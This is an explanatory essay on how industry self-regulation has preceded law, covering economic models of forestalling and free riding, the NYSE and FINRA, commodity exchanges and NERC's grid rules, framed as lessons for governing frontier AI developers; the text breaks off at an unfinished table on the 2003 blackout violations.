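# When Industry Self-Regulation Comes Before Law: The Record and What It Implies for Frontier AI

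## What self-regulation before law is

Self-regulation means that firms in an industry write rules and apply them to themselves, either singly or through a common body. Stock exchanges disciplined their members long before the United States had a federal securities statute. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, advertisers, social media companies and crypto trading platforms have since written codes on matters that no law yet covered. From 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models began to publish policies on how they would test those models for severe risks. Some of these rules carried real penalties, while others were little more than published promises. Legislatures later copied some into statute, replaced others with quite different laws, and did not act on the rest.

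Governments and scholars do not agree on what "self-regulation" covers. *Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001) collected the definitions then in official use and found that they conflict. An Australian government guide reserved the term for rules that an industry both writes and enforces alone. A Canadian guide used it for professions that govern themselves under powers delegated by the state, and stated that "there is nothing voluntary about self regulation". Economists sometimes define it by its results. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), for example, defines it as providing public goods beyond what the law requires. That definition would exclude codes that changed nobody's behaviour, and the history contains such codes, so it is safer to define self-regulation by who writes the rules and who applies them.

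Government-run voluntary programmes resemble industry self-regulation, but an agency sets them up instead of the industry. Inaraja Vera's *Voluntary Regulation* (2025) uses that term for official initiatives that persuade firms and citizens instead of ordering them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone had developed more than 60 by 2011. The difference is easy to overlook because some of the best measurements of what firms do without a mandate come from these government programmes.

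### The state's part

Black sorted collective self-regulation into four forms according to its relationship with government. From the least state involvement to the most, they are:

- Voluntary: the government has no part in it, direct or indirect.
- Adopted under threat of law ("coerced", in Black's vocabulary): the industry writes and imposes rules because it expects a statute otherwise. The government may already have taken a power to impose rules if the industry fails to.
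- Approved by government: the industry writes the rules and a public authority signs them off.
- Required by statute ("mandated"): the government requires or designates a body to write and enforce rules inside a framework that the government sets.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, usually funded by its members, that writes and enforces rules for an industry. An SRO is supervised if a government agency must approve its rules or can review its penalties. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is a supervised SRO.

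It is hard to be confident that a code is purely voluntary, because an industry can feel the threat of regulation even when nobody has voiced it. Codes also move from one form to another as politics changes. Black notes that British and Australian government guides advised against self-regulation where public interest is high or the activity is especially dangerous. Chemicals and nuclear power, two of the industries best known for their private codes, seem to fit that description.

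### Why firms restrain themselves

Self-regulation costs money, and a competitor who skips it can charge less. Lenox points out that in a market without imperfections, rivals would eventually drive out any firm that regulated itself. So some gain has to offset the cost, and the literature offers roughly three candidates.

One is a shared reputation. Outsiders can rarely tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one, so they judge the industry as a whole, and a disaster at one company brings protests, lawsuits and new rules for all of them. Lenox and co-workers call this a "reputation commons" because, like a fishery, it is shared by everyone and any one user can ruin it. The argument depends on outsiders' ignorance, since if customers and activists could measure each firm accurately, a clean firm could advertise its record and would not need a joint programme. Barnett and King (2008),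 in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found evidence of the commons in data on American chemical companies. The harm that one firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis, then shrank after the industry set up a common programme.

Expertise is another motive. Engineers inside an industry know where the dangers lie and which precautions are cheap, and the rules they write are likely to cost the industry less than rules written by a ministry. *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black 2002) treats it as a familiar point that a government cannot know as much about an industry as the industry knows about itself. It also describes a more radical view, that no single actor has all the knowledge a complex problem demands. If that is right, expertise is a good reason for involving the industry in writing rules, but not for letting it write them alone.

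The remaining motive is forestalling: using self-regulation to delay, weaken or avoid a law. Economists have worked this one out most fully.

### The forestalling model and its test

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) adapts an economic model in which an established firm invests heavily, for instance in extra capacity, so that a newcomer would lose money by entering the market. In the adapted model, consumers take the newcomer's place and decide whether to enter politics. To get a law, they must inform themselves, organise and lobby, which they will do only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Firms act before consumers decide, and can change whether a campaign is worthwhile.

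A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them $40 million. If firms do nothing, consumers will campaign, because they gain $60 million on balance. If firms voluntarily supply improvements worth $65 million, the law would add only $35 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so consumers won't campaign. The firms have done much less than the law would have required, yet consumers are slightly better off, with $65 million instead of $60 million. Maxwell and co-authors derive conditions under which self-regulation, if it happens, leaves nobody worse off. Unlike the incumbent in the ordinary entry model, which invests to worsen a newcomer's prospects, these firms deter their opponents by making them better off.

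In the model, firms offer just enough restraint to make a campaign pointless, which need not be in proportion to the harm they cause. They offer less as campaigning gets more expensive, and nothing if the public cannot organise at all. Segerson and Miceli, in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, reached a compatible result by modelling a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. With a single firm, a voluntary agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how much pollution the firm cuts depends on the probability of legislation.

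For their test, Maxwell and colleagues took data on releases of toxic chemicals and used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Where many people already belong to such groups, the next campaign should be cheaper to launch. Firms did cut their releases faster in states with larger memberships. This is what the model predicts, though the stand-in is a loose one. A state full of conservationists probably also has greener customers, more watchful neighbours and stricter inspectors, and any of these could produce the same pattern without anyone fearing a new law. (Researchers have since put the mechanism to the public directly, in survey experiments.)

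Such influences have been hard to separate in other cases too. In the 1990s the EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Early studies attributed significant reductions to the programme. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, report that a later analysis found no such effect after accounting for changes over time.

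In metal finishing, a trade of mostly small shops that plate and coat metal parts, a voluntary programme and a threatened rule ran side by side. The EPA proposed new wastewater limits in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. The agency and several trade associations also ran the Strategic Goals Program, whose members promised to meet seven environmental targets by 2002. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 199 plants, 65 of them members. Average air emissions fell by 7% among members between 1995 and 2003 and by 56% among non-members, although a few very dirty plants dominate the second figure. After adjustment for differences between plants, membership made no statistically detectable difference over the whole period, while exposure to the threatened rule was associated with large cuts by members and non-members alike. The timing also suggests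 that the threatened rule mattered, because members lagged behind other plants in the early years and outpaced them later, around the time the proposed rule became stricter.

They measured the threat by the change in the share of a plant's emissions that fell under the proposed rule. A plant that dropped a covered chemical for any reason, such as a new solvent supplier, would lower both that share and its total emissions, so some of the correlation comes from the measure itself. The finding that the voluntary programme added little does not have this problem and seems the firmer of the two.

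Inaraja Vera disputes the idea that voluntary schemes need a threat behind them, and argues that the prospect of a future mandate can even reduce enrolment. But the programmes in question include federal conservation schemes that pay farmers to take land out of production, and payment can persuade people to join without a threat. An industry writing its own code normally doesn't offer such payments, so the remaining incentives are reputation and fear of law.

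### Free riding

Free riding means taking advantage of an industry's self-regulation programme without contributing to it. A firm can do this because it benefits from the industry's good reputation, and from the absence of a law, whether or not it helped to secure them.

Suppose ten firms would each lose $10 million if a certain law passed, and the law has a 60% chance of passing. Each firm then faces an expected cost of $6 million. A joint safety programme would cost each firm $2 million and cut the chance to 20%. Each firm's expected cost would fall to $4 million, made up of $2 million for the programme and $2 million for the remaining risk, so all ten would be better off with the programme than without it. If each firm accounts for an equal share of the cut, one firm quietly dropping out would raise the law's chance of passing by 4 percentage points, to 24%.

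| Cost per firm, in $ million | Programme | Expected cost of the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All ten take part | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| The firm that drops out | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Each of the nine that stay | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The defector saves $2 million and loses $0.4 million through the higher chance of a law, a net gain of $1.6 million. Every other firm has the same incentive to leave. Once only five remain, the members' total cost is back at $6 million, and the programme no longer benefits even them. To keep a firm in, the programme needs a sanction (a fine, public naming, loss of insurance, expulsion) that costs the firm more than $1.6 million. That figure assumes the programme catches every defector. If it catches only half, the sanction has to exceed $3.2 million, which is more than compliance costs.

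The result assumes that each firm makes a small, equal contribution. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, consider a case where a single firm's choice can decide the outcome. Two identical firms emit 10 units of pollution each, and a regulator wants the total cut from 20 to 16. If the firms don't meet that target voluntarily, the regulator will impose a tax that leaves each with a profit of $64. If both cooperate, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one does, it must cut all 4 units and earns $84, while the free rider earns $100. Both firms would prefer to be the free rider, but a firm that sees the other refuse still does better by making all the cuts, because it earns $84 instead of $64. So one firm cuts 4 units, the other cuts none, and the industry meets the target without the tax.

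The same thing can happen among the ten firms. Suppose legislators will hold off only if at least eight join, so that the chance of a law is 20% with eight or more members and 60% with fewer. If exactly eight join, any member that left would save $2 million but lose $4 million in expectation, so the eight stay and the other two free ride. But it is also stable for nobody to join, because a firm that joined alone would pay $2 million without lowering the chance of a law. Dawson and Segerson find a similar extra equilibrium in their own example when the regulator's target is stricter. Whether an industry needs penalties therefore depends a good deal on its structure. A few large firms, each able to end the arrangement by leaving, may keep it going without penalties, but hundreds of small firms probably won't.

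Industry bodies often have few ways to punish firms. New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfish, but the law forbids companies to destroy a rival's property, and antitrust law stops them from organising a boycott. As Lenox observes, even fines may worry competition authorities, and a firm that dislikes its penalty can usually resign. Delmas and Keller (2005) note that most voluntary programmes have no explicit sanctions against free riders. Enforcement also costs money. In *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) criticise earlier theory for overlooking this cost. In the ten-firm example, the programme saves the industry $20 million in total, and any spending on inspectors reduces that saving.

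A programme without checks may also attract firms with poor records, because they have the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings (economists call this adverse selection). Once a firm has joined, it has less reason to keep spending on safety (moral hazard). Some sociologists argue that shame, peer pressure and professional norms can make members keep their commitments without formal penalties. Lenox doubts this, based on evidence from the American chemical industry in the early 1990s.

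### Two outcomes, four endings

Enforcement of an industry's rules is separate from their codification. Enforcement means that somebody checked firms' conduct and penalized those that broke the rules. The evidence for it is a record of inspections, fines, named offenders and expulsions. Codification means that a legislature or agency adopted the industry's existing rules, or their substance, as statute or binding regulation.

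Under the forestalling model, strict private enforcement should make codification less likely, because a programme that works well removes the public's reason to campaign for a law. A weakly enforced code can still give legislators a ready-made text when they want to pass one.

Legislators often act after a trigger event, meaning an accident, scandal or collapse. *Organizations, Regulation, and Economic Behavior* (Schneiberg and Bartley, 2008) describes how such crises put companies on the defensive and let outsiders into policymaking. A self-regulatory regime can then end in one of four ways.

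A self-regulatory regime may stay in place under public supervision, with an agency reviewing what the private body does. Legislators may also copy its rules into law or replace the regime, occasionally at the industry's own request. On one account that Schneiberg and Bartley review, American railroads sought federal regulation because free riding kept breaking up their private agreements to limit competition, and Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Or the state may leave the regime alone, though the regime may still change. *Does self-regulation work?*, a 2025 study of the Dutch Securities Institute, the securities industry's self-regulatory organization, found that such a body can keep functioning through a series of changes that only make it stricter.

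When an industry escapes regulation, that is only weak evidence that its self-regulation forestalled the law. The EPA exempted metal finishers from its final rule in 2003, just after their voluntary programme ended, but Brouhle and colleagues report that the agency's stated reason was an analysis showing that the rule would close half of the trade's job shops.

### Features to watch

Six features affect how a regime turns out, and an outsider can look for all of them in a programme's documents and track record.

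- Breadth of membership. Below some number of members the programme costs more than it saves, and a firm that never joined can still cause the accident that disgraces everyone.
- Precision of the rules. Nobody can punish a breach that nobody can identify. The metal finishers had numerical targets, such as a 50% cut in water use, but measured them from 1992, so a plant could join years later and count reductions it had already made.
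- Outside monitoring, ideally a third-party audit: a check by someone who is neither the firm nor its trade association. The metal finishers' programme collected yearly performance surveys but did not give the EPA data that would identify individual plants.
- Costly sanctions. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, has to exceed what a firm saves by cheating. Expulsion meets that test only if membership is worth something.
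- Independence of the body that judges. A trade association lives on its members' support and spends much of its effort lobbying for them, which makes it an awkward prosecutor.
- A backstop, meaning a public authority that can act against a firm when self-regulation fails to. A company can resign from a private programme to escape a fine, but it cannot resign from the jurisdiction of a state.

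## Stock and commodity exchanges

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traces its origin to 1792, when 24 brokers agreed to favour one another in their dealings and to charge customers a commission of at least a quarter of one percent. Fixed minimum commissions, a form of price-fixing, lasted until 1975. Over the same period, the exchange also developed rules that benefited investors considerably. No federal law governed how it ran its market until 1934.

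### The rulebook before 1934

The rules for listed companies dealt mainly with disclosure. Pirrong's *Exchanges* recounts how the NYSE imposed increasingly strict requirements on these companies from 1869. Around 1900 it began to make newly listed companies promise to publish annual accounts. In 1910 it closed its "unlisted department", where the shares of more secretive companies had traded, and in 1933 it told new applicants to have independent accountants audit their books. A company that defrauded its shareholders could lose its listing.

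One committee heard disputes over contracts and another investigated manipulators, but a governing committee made the final decision, and the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* describes it as lenient unless the exchange itself was in danger. Courts rarely intervened. In *Belton v. Hatch* (1888), New York's highest court likened the NYSE to a private business club, which left disciplined members little hope of winning in court. Expulsion was still a heavy penalty. A seat on the exchange sold for as much as $625,000 in 1929, partly because it gave access to the exchange's fixed commissions, so price-fixing also gave members more to lose if they were expelled.

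The NYSE banned fictitious trades, in which the same people are both buyer and seller, to give an impression of activity. It did not ban stock pools, groups of traders who combined their money to trade a single company's shares, often while talking the shares up. The SEC Historical Society reports that the exchange refused when President Herbert Hoover asked it to outlaw pools. The exchange also did not stop company directors from trading on inside information, and it had no authority over securities that traded elsewhere, which included many of the riskiest new issues.

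### Did the rules protect investors?

Paul Mahoney, a law professor, made the best-known case for these rules in *The Exchange as Regulator* (1997). An exchange makes money from trading, and people trade more where they expect fair treatment, so its members gain from rules that protect customers. Mahoney also points out that much of what Congress enacted in 1934 resembled existing NYSE rules. Stringham, an economist, likewise presents competing private rulebooks as an attractive alternative to uniform government regulation. The argument holds only if customers can tell a well-run exchange from a badly run one and take their business to the well-run one, and if members don't earn more from the abuse than from the extra trade.

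George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) reports that just before the 1934 statute, independent accountants audited about 94% of NYSE companies. Nearly all the companies reported net income, and about 62% disclosed sales. Benston compared the share prices of companies that already published sales figures with those of companies the law forced to start, and found no measurable benefit from the requirement.

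Irwin Friend and Randolph Westerfield disputed the statistics in 1975, and in 1983 Joel Seligman, a historian of securities regulation, responded by documenting a long record of fraud and concealment that such averages don't capture. The test also compares only companies that disclosed a fair amount with companies that disclosed somewhat more, so it can't show how investors would have fared without any exchange rules, or whether the published figures were true. More than a third of the companies on the country's most demanding exchange still did not disclose their sales.

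Carol Simon's 1989 comparison of new issues on and off the NYSE comes closer to testing the exchange itself. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to register and disclose information before selling new securities to the public. Simon measured how issues sold before and after the act performed over the following years. Before the act, the shares of companies selling to the public for the first time did badly relative to the market if they traded outside the NYSE, which suggests that buyers had overpaid. NYSE issues showed no such pattern. After the act, the average performance of issues off the exchange improved, while that of NYSE issues changed little.

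This is probably the best evidence that the NYSE's private rules did something useful, though companies listed there tended to be larger and older and may have been safer for reasons unrelated to the rules. Returns on new issues also varied less after the act. Better information would have that effect, but so would keeping risky companies from selling shares to the public at all. Either way, the NYSE's rules did not protect buyers of shares that weren't listed there, and those buyers seem to have needed protection most.

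Later research on the pools is more favorable to the exchange than Congress was. Mahoney in 1999, and then Guolin Jiang, Mahoney and Jianping Mei in 2005, studied trading in the stocks that 1920s pools had targeted. Volume and prices rose while the pools operated, but the researchers found little sign of the later collapse they would expect if the pools had inflated prices artificially. The pools look more like informed traders than manipulators, though they could still harm people who sold them shares without knowing what they knew. If the finding is right, the NYSE refused to ban a practice that did less damage than people believed. The refusal still badly hurt the exchange, because the pools became a main argument for federal law.

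### Corners in the commodity markets

Commodity exchanges offer a harder test of self-regulation because some of their own members profited from an abuse called a "corner". A futures contract is a promise to deliver goods such as wheat at a set price on a later date. Suppose a trader holds contracts to receive 5 million bushels of wheat in Chicago in May, but only 3 million can get there in time at a normal cost. Sellers who can't deliver must pay the trader to release them, and the trader can largely set the price. Corners hurt these sellers and also make futures prices a worse guide for the farmers and millers who rely on them.

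Pirrong (1995), in *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges*, examined ten exchanges before laws prohibited manipulation and found that they took few measures against it, if any. Exchanges did more about other problems, such as default and contract disputes. The Chicago Board of Trade adopted rules on performance bonds in 1867, suspended members who broke their contracts, and barred other members from trading with them. In 1891, a Minneapolis grain exchange developed the modern clearinghouse, which spreads the risk of default among all members. Merchants around the world sent cotton disputes to arbitrators in Liverpool instead of to the courts.

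Pirrong explains the difference by who gains and who loses from a rule. All members can expect to gain from a rule on defaults, because nobody knows in advance whether they will be the bankrupt or the bankrupt's creditor. A rule against corners, however, transfers a large sum from one group of members to another. The exchanges also had a respectable reason not to intervene in corners, since a committee with the power to rewrite contracts during a corner could use it to rescue its friends. Members seem to have preferred an occasional corner to that risk. Pirrong favors penalizing corners afterward, based on the harm done.

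The Chicago Board of Trade had already met the same problem in the 1860s with the owners of the city's grain warehouses. Warehousemen mixed as much poor grain into good grain as each official grade allowed, and they traded on private knowledge of how much was in store. The Board tried to make them accept better grading and publish their stocks, but it could only punish them by expelling them, and they earned more from these practices than membership was worth to them. Negotiation also failed, because nobody could find an enforceable way to compensate them. The Board therefore asked the Illinois legislature to regulate the warehouses, and it did. The warehousemen sued, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate them.

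This helps reconcile Mahoney and Pirrong. The exchanges wrote and enforced good rules where nearly every member stood to benefit, but did badly when a rule would have taken money from powerful members. Congress legislated where they had failed, passing the Grain Futures Act in 1922 and the Commodity Exchange Act in 1936. Pirrong notes in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act* that the Supreme Court relied heavily on evidence of widespread manipulation when it upheld federal regulation of futures.

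### The 1934 act, the Whitney scandal and the Maloney Act

The trigger event for the stock exchanges was the crash of 1929 and the depression that followed. The NYSE introduced some reforms of its own, but too late to prevent Congress from legislating. Even so, hardly anyone in Washington proposed that civil servants police the trading floor day to day. Thomas Corcoran, who helped draft the bill, told the Senate in February 1934 that he believed in stock exchanges and wanted to regulate them as a matter of "sheer economic wisdom", according to testimony reproduced by the SEC Historical Society.

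The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 was a compromise, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes as a heavily watered-down version of the original bill. The act required exchanges to register with a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and to police their own members under its oversight. Jennings observes in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* that the act built on the exchanges' existing internal government. It turned their private disclosure requirements into a federal duty for listed companies and made fictitious trades illegal. It also went beyond the exchanges' rules by banning manipulation in general, limiting short-term trading by company insiders, and giving the federal government control over how much investors could borrow to buy shares.

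William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". He soon had reason to intervene. Richard Whitney, president of the NYSE from 1930 to 1935, had led its fight against the 1934 act. His brokerage firm collapsed in March 1938, revealing that he had been stealing for years, including from a fund the exchange kept for the families of dead members, and he went to prison.

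The Whitney scandal ended the old leadership's resistance to reform. The exchange reorganised, hired a salaried president, William McChesney Martin, and gave the public representation on its board. In an October 1938 speech, reproduced by the SEC Historical Society, Martin said that the exchange "welcomes government regulation and supervision".

Discipline was slower to change. The exchange took no action against members involved in the Whitney affair. That December, a critic quoted by the SEC Historical Society wrote that the balance between exchanges and government would not be right until the rules applied to "the little fellow and the big shot alike".

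After the 1934 act, many securities still traded "over the counter", through dealers who belonged to no exchange and had no comparable body to discipline them. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form one under SEC supervision, and they created the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). To deal with free riding, Congress let the NASD forbid its members to give non-members the trade discounts they gave each other, despite the usual antitrust bar on boycotts. A dealer who stayed out could therefore hardly compete. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public.

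### What the SEC gained

Congress greatly expanded the SEC's role in 1975. A Cato Institute essay uses the term "federalization" for the long shift in which the private bodies kept their staff and daily work while the SEC gained more and more control over their rules and decisions.

| | Before 1934 | After the 1934 and 1938 acts | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by listed companies | Exchange listing rules | Federal duty, plus exchange listing rules | The same |
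| Rules for brokers | Exchanges write them; no equivalent over the counter | Exchanges and the NASD write them; the SEC can change exchange rules on certain subjects | Private bodies still write them; the SEC approves most in advance and can amend any |
| Penalties | The exchange decides | The SEC can review NASD penalties but not those of exchanges | The SEC can review both |
| Commissions | The exchange sets a minimum | The exchange sets a minimum | Brokers compete on price |

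The powers that survived mostly involved laborious work: drafting detailed rules, inspecting firms and bringing routine cases. The fixed commission, the brokers' oldest rule and the one that most plainly served their own interests, was abolished.

### The Nasdaq price-quoting affair

By the 1990s the NASD had worked under SEC supervision for half a century. It also owned Nasdaq, an electronic market in which competing dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each stock. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is a cost to investors and income to dealers. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, so a spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents.

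William Christie and Paul Schultz, two finance professors, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks using data from 1991. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never posted a price ending in an odd eighth of a dollar (one, three, five or seven eighths). With only even eighths in use, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. At that spread, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the posted prices would lose $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Comparable stocks on the NYSE and the American Stock Exchange showed no such lack of odd eighths.

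Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers might be colluding tacitly. Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Almost at once, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The sudden change fits poorly with a more innocent theory, that traders round prices to make bargaining quicker, because news coverage would probably not have ended such a habit so fast.

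The Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers in 1996, and dealers later paid investors about $1 billion to end a private lawsuit. In August 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq adequately and that the dealers had unduly influenced its regulatory work. The NASD had pursued day traders, whom the dealers disliked, more energetically than it pursued the dealers. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the NASD's settlement order contained 14 undertakings, including requirements for public and other non-industry representation in its governance. The NASD also promised to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

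The NASD had compulsory membership, precise rules, real penalties and a federal supervisor, but it was not independent of the dealers whose market it owned. Two academics using a database found the problem with Nasdaq spreads before the NASD or the SEC did. The SEC had the authority to investigate the spreads earlier, so the failure was partly its own. Once the evidence was public, though, the SEC could force the NASD to reorganise, which no outsider could have done to the old NYSE.

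### How FINRA works

The NASD sold Nasdaq, and on July 30, 2007 it combined its work with the NYSE's regulation of member firms to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA (SEC, 2008). FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them, and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law. Its members fund it through fees. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), which weakens any incentive to punish firms for the money.

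FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 from the industry, and the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large ones (FINRA, *Election Notice*, 2026). The board appoints the rest, including the public governors, from a nominating committee's candidates. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes a similar body for AI companies, notes that the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules. Thomas adds that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so political pressure on the SEC could reach FINRA too.

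The public majority may not last. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. FINRA argues that the conflict behind the 1996 order ended with the sale of Nasdaq, and that the industry's expertise would improve the board's work. The first argument is partly right, but the dealers' influence in the 1990s did not come only from the NASD's ownership of a market, and FINRA's members would still choose many of the people who oversee their own regulator.

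A disciplinary case usually begins with an examination, a complaint or a tip. If the firm or broker doesn't settle, a FINRA hearing panel decides the case. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. Eric Smith's case, described in InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026), followed this path. Smith controlled a brokerage firm but never registered with FINRA. After a routine examination and investors' complaints, FINRA found that he had used false or misleading statements to sell bonds to four investors, who put in $130,000. FINRA ordered him to repay the money and barred him from the industry. The SEC agreed, and in 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that FINRA's authority extends to anyone who controls a member firm.

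A firm that FINRA expels can seldom stay in the business, so the penalty outweighs the gains from most cheating. Detection is less certain. After the financier Allen Stanford's multi-billion-dollar fraud collapsed in 2009, a review that FINRA commissioned found that its staff had received warnings from several sources years earlier and failed to pursue them properly. The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that examiners in its Texas office had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme.

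### The constitutional challenge

FINRA's severity has led to legal challenges, which rest on three main arguments. The first is that Congress may not give coercive power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of it. The second is that people who wield significant federal power must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause prescribes, and FINRA's officials are not. The third is that a person accused of fraud may be entitled to a jury, which FINRA does not provide. The third argument became stronger in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC itself must go before a jury to seek fines for fraud.

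Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues on behalf of the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates against regulation, that if FINRA enforces federal law, it exercises executive power and needs properly appointed officers. FINRA replies, in its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), that it is a private corporation carrying on a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation. That is historically sound, but the tradition has changed a good deal. The old NYSE could only expel a broker from a club, whereas Congress gave FINRA the power to exclude one, in practice, from the occupation. Closer SEC control would help FINRA answer the complaint about private power, but it would also reduce the speed and independence that justify a private regulator.

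The leading case concerns Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA fined $2.3 million and ordered expelled in 2022. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. It gave Alpine no wider relief, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on June 2, 2025, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). In April 2026 a trial judge dismissed the whole lawsuit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA won on seven of eight counts and that the judge found it to be a private entity under sufficient SEC oversight. She ruled that her court had no jurisdiction over the eighth count, which concerned the right to a jury. Financial Planning's *Alpine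 to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine plans to appeal.

The jury question remains open. In Smith's case, the Sixth Circuit declined to decide it because he had not raised it before the SEC, but the majority remarked that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial. Another broker's case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, is before the D.C. Circuit, which had not scheduled argument when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed its brief in July. Two more brokerage firms, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, sued in Delaware in April, as InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026) reports. For now, FINRA keeps its power to fine, bar and expel, and the main victory for its challengers is the D.C. Circuit's limit on fast-track expulsion.

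## The North American power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, writes and enforces the rules meant to keep the high-voltage grid of the United States and much of Canada from collapsing. Until 2007 those rules were voluntary in the United States. The industry asked Congress for years to make them mandatory, but Congress acted only after the worst blackout in North American history.

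### Peer pressure

On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. *Milestones*, NERC's official chronology, records that a 1967 bill would have created a council to coordinate the power industry. Congress did not pass it, but the bill and a recommendation from the federal power regulator prompted utilities to set up their own body in June 1968, which they named the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC). In Black's classification, this looks like self-regulation adopted under threat of law.

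The central rule, known as "N minus 1", required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single power plant or line. Suppose three lines feed a city and each can carry 500 megawatts. Together they may carry only 1,000, because if one fails, the other two must be able to carry the full flow. After a failure, operators had at most 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. In this example, they would have to cut the flow to 500 megawatts, disconnecting customers if necessary. Other rules covered warnings to neighbouring utilities, emergency plans and training.

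NERC could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. It relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest of all those involved", according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). This arrangement made some sense because a failure in one utility's territory can spread to the next within seconds, so every utility had a reason to watch its neighbours. Most utilities were also monopolies that did not compete for customers.

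Competition weakened that arrangement in the 1990s. In the example above, the N-minus-1 rule leaves 500 megawatts of capacity idle. A company in a competitive market can profit by using that capacity, while its neighbours bear much of the risk.

After two large blackouts in the West in 1996, some utilities there signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards, but the agreements bound only the companies that signed. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997), NERC's board voted in January 1997 to require its regional councils to follow all its policies, reasoning that "peer pressure will not be sufficient". The vote gave NERC no legal power over a utility that refused to comply.

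### An industry asks for a law

Later in 1997, a government task force and an expert panel convened by NERC both concluded that the rules needed the force of law. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a twenty-year review in the *Energy Law Journal*, describes how NERC then redesigned itself along the lines of the self-regulatory bodies that the SEC supervises. In February 1999, NERC's board approved the text of a bill, which private utilities, publicly owned utilities, rural cooperatives and large industrial customers all supported. Like the Chicago Board of Trade in its dispute with the warehousemen, the industry wanted the state to supply a penalty that the industry could not impose itself.

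Even so, the bill stalled for six years. Disagreements over the role of regional bodies and the division of power between states and the federal government had already slowed drafting. The Senate passed a reliability bill in June 2000, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Electricity legislation goes to US House* (2000) reports that a dispute involving the chairman of the House Commerce Committee held up action in the House. The Senate approved similar provisions twice more, the second time in July 2003, weeks before the blackout.

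### August 14, 2003

At 3:05 that afternoon, the grid around Cleveland and Akron was within its limits and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a high-voltage line belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, touched a tree and shut down. Two more of the company's main lines failed the same way within the hour. FirstEnergy's alarm system had stopped working, and its operators did not understand how fast conditions were deteriorating. Shortly after 4:10, the failure spread far beyond Ohio. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, some of whom had no power for four days. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

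The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was set up the day after the August 2003 blackout. It listed seven violations of NERC's policies, all identified by NERC's own investigators. FirstEnergy committed four, and the other three involved MISO and PJM, which monitored the grid across wider regions.

| Organisation | Violation |
|---|---|
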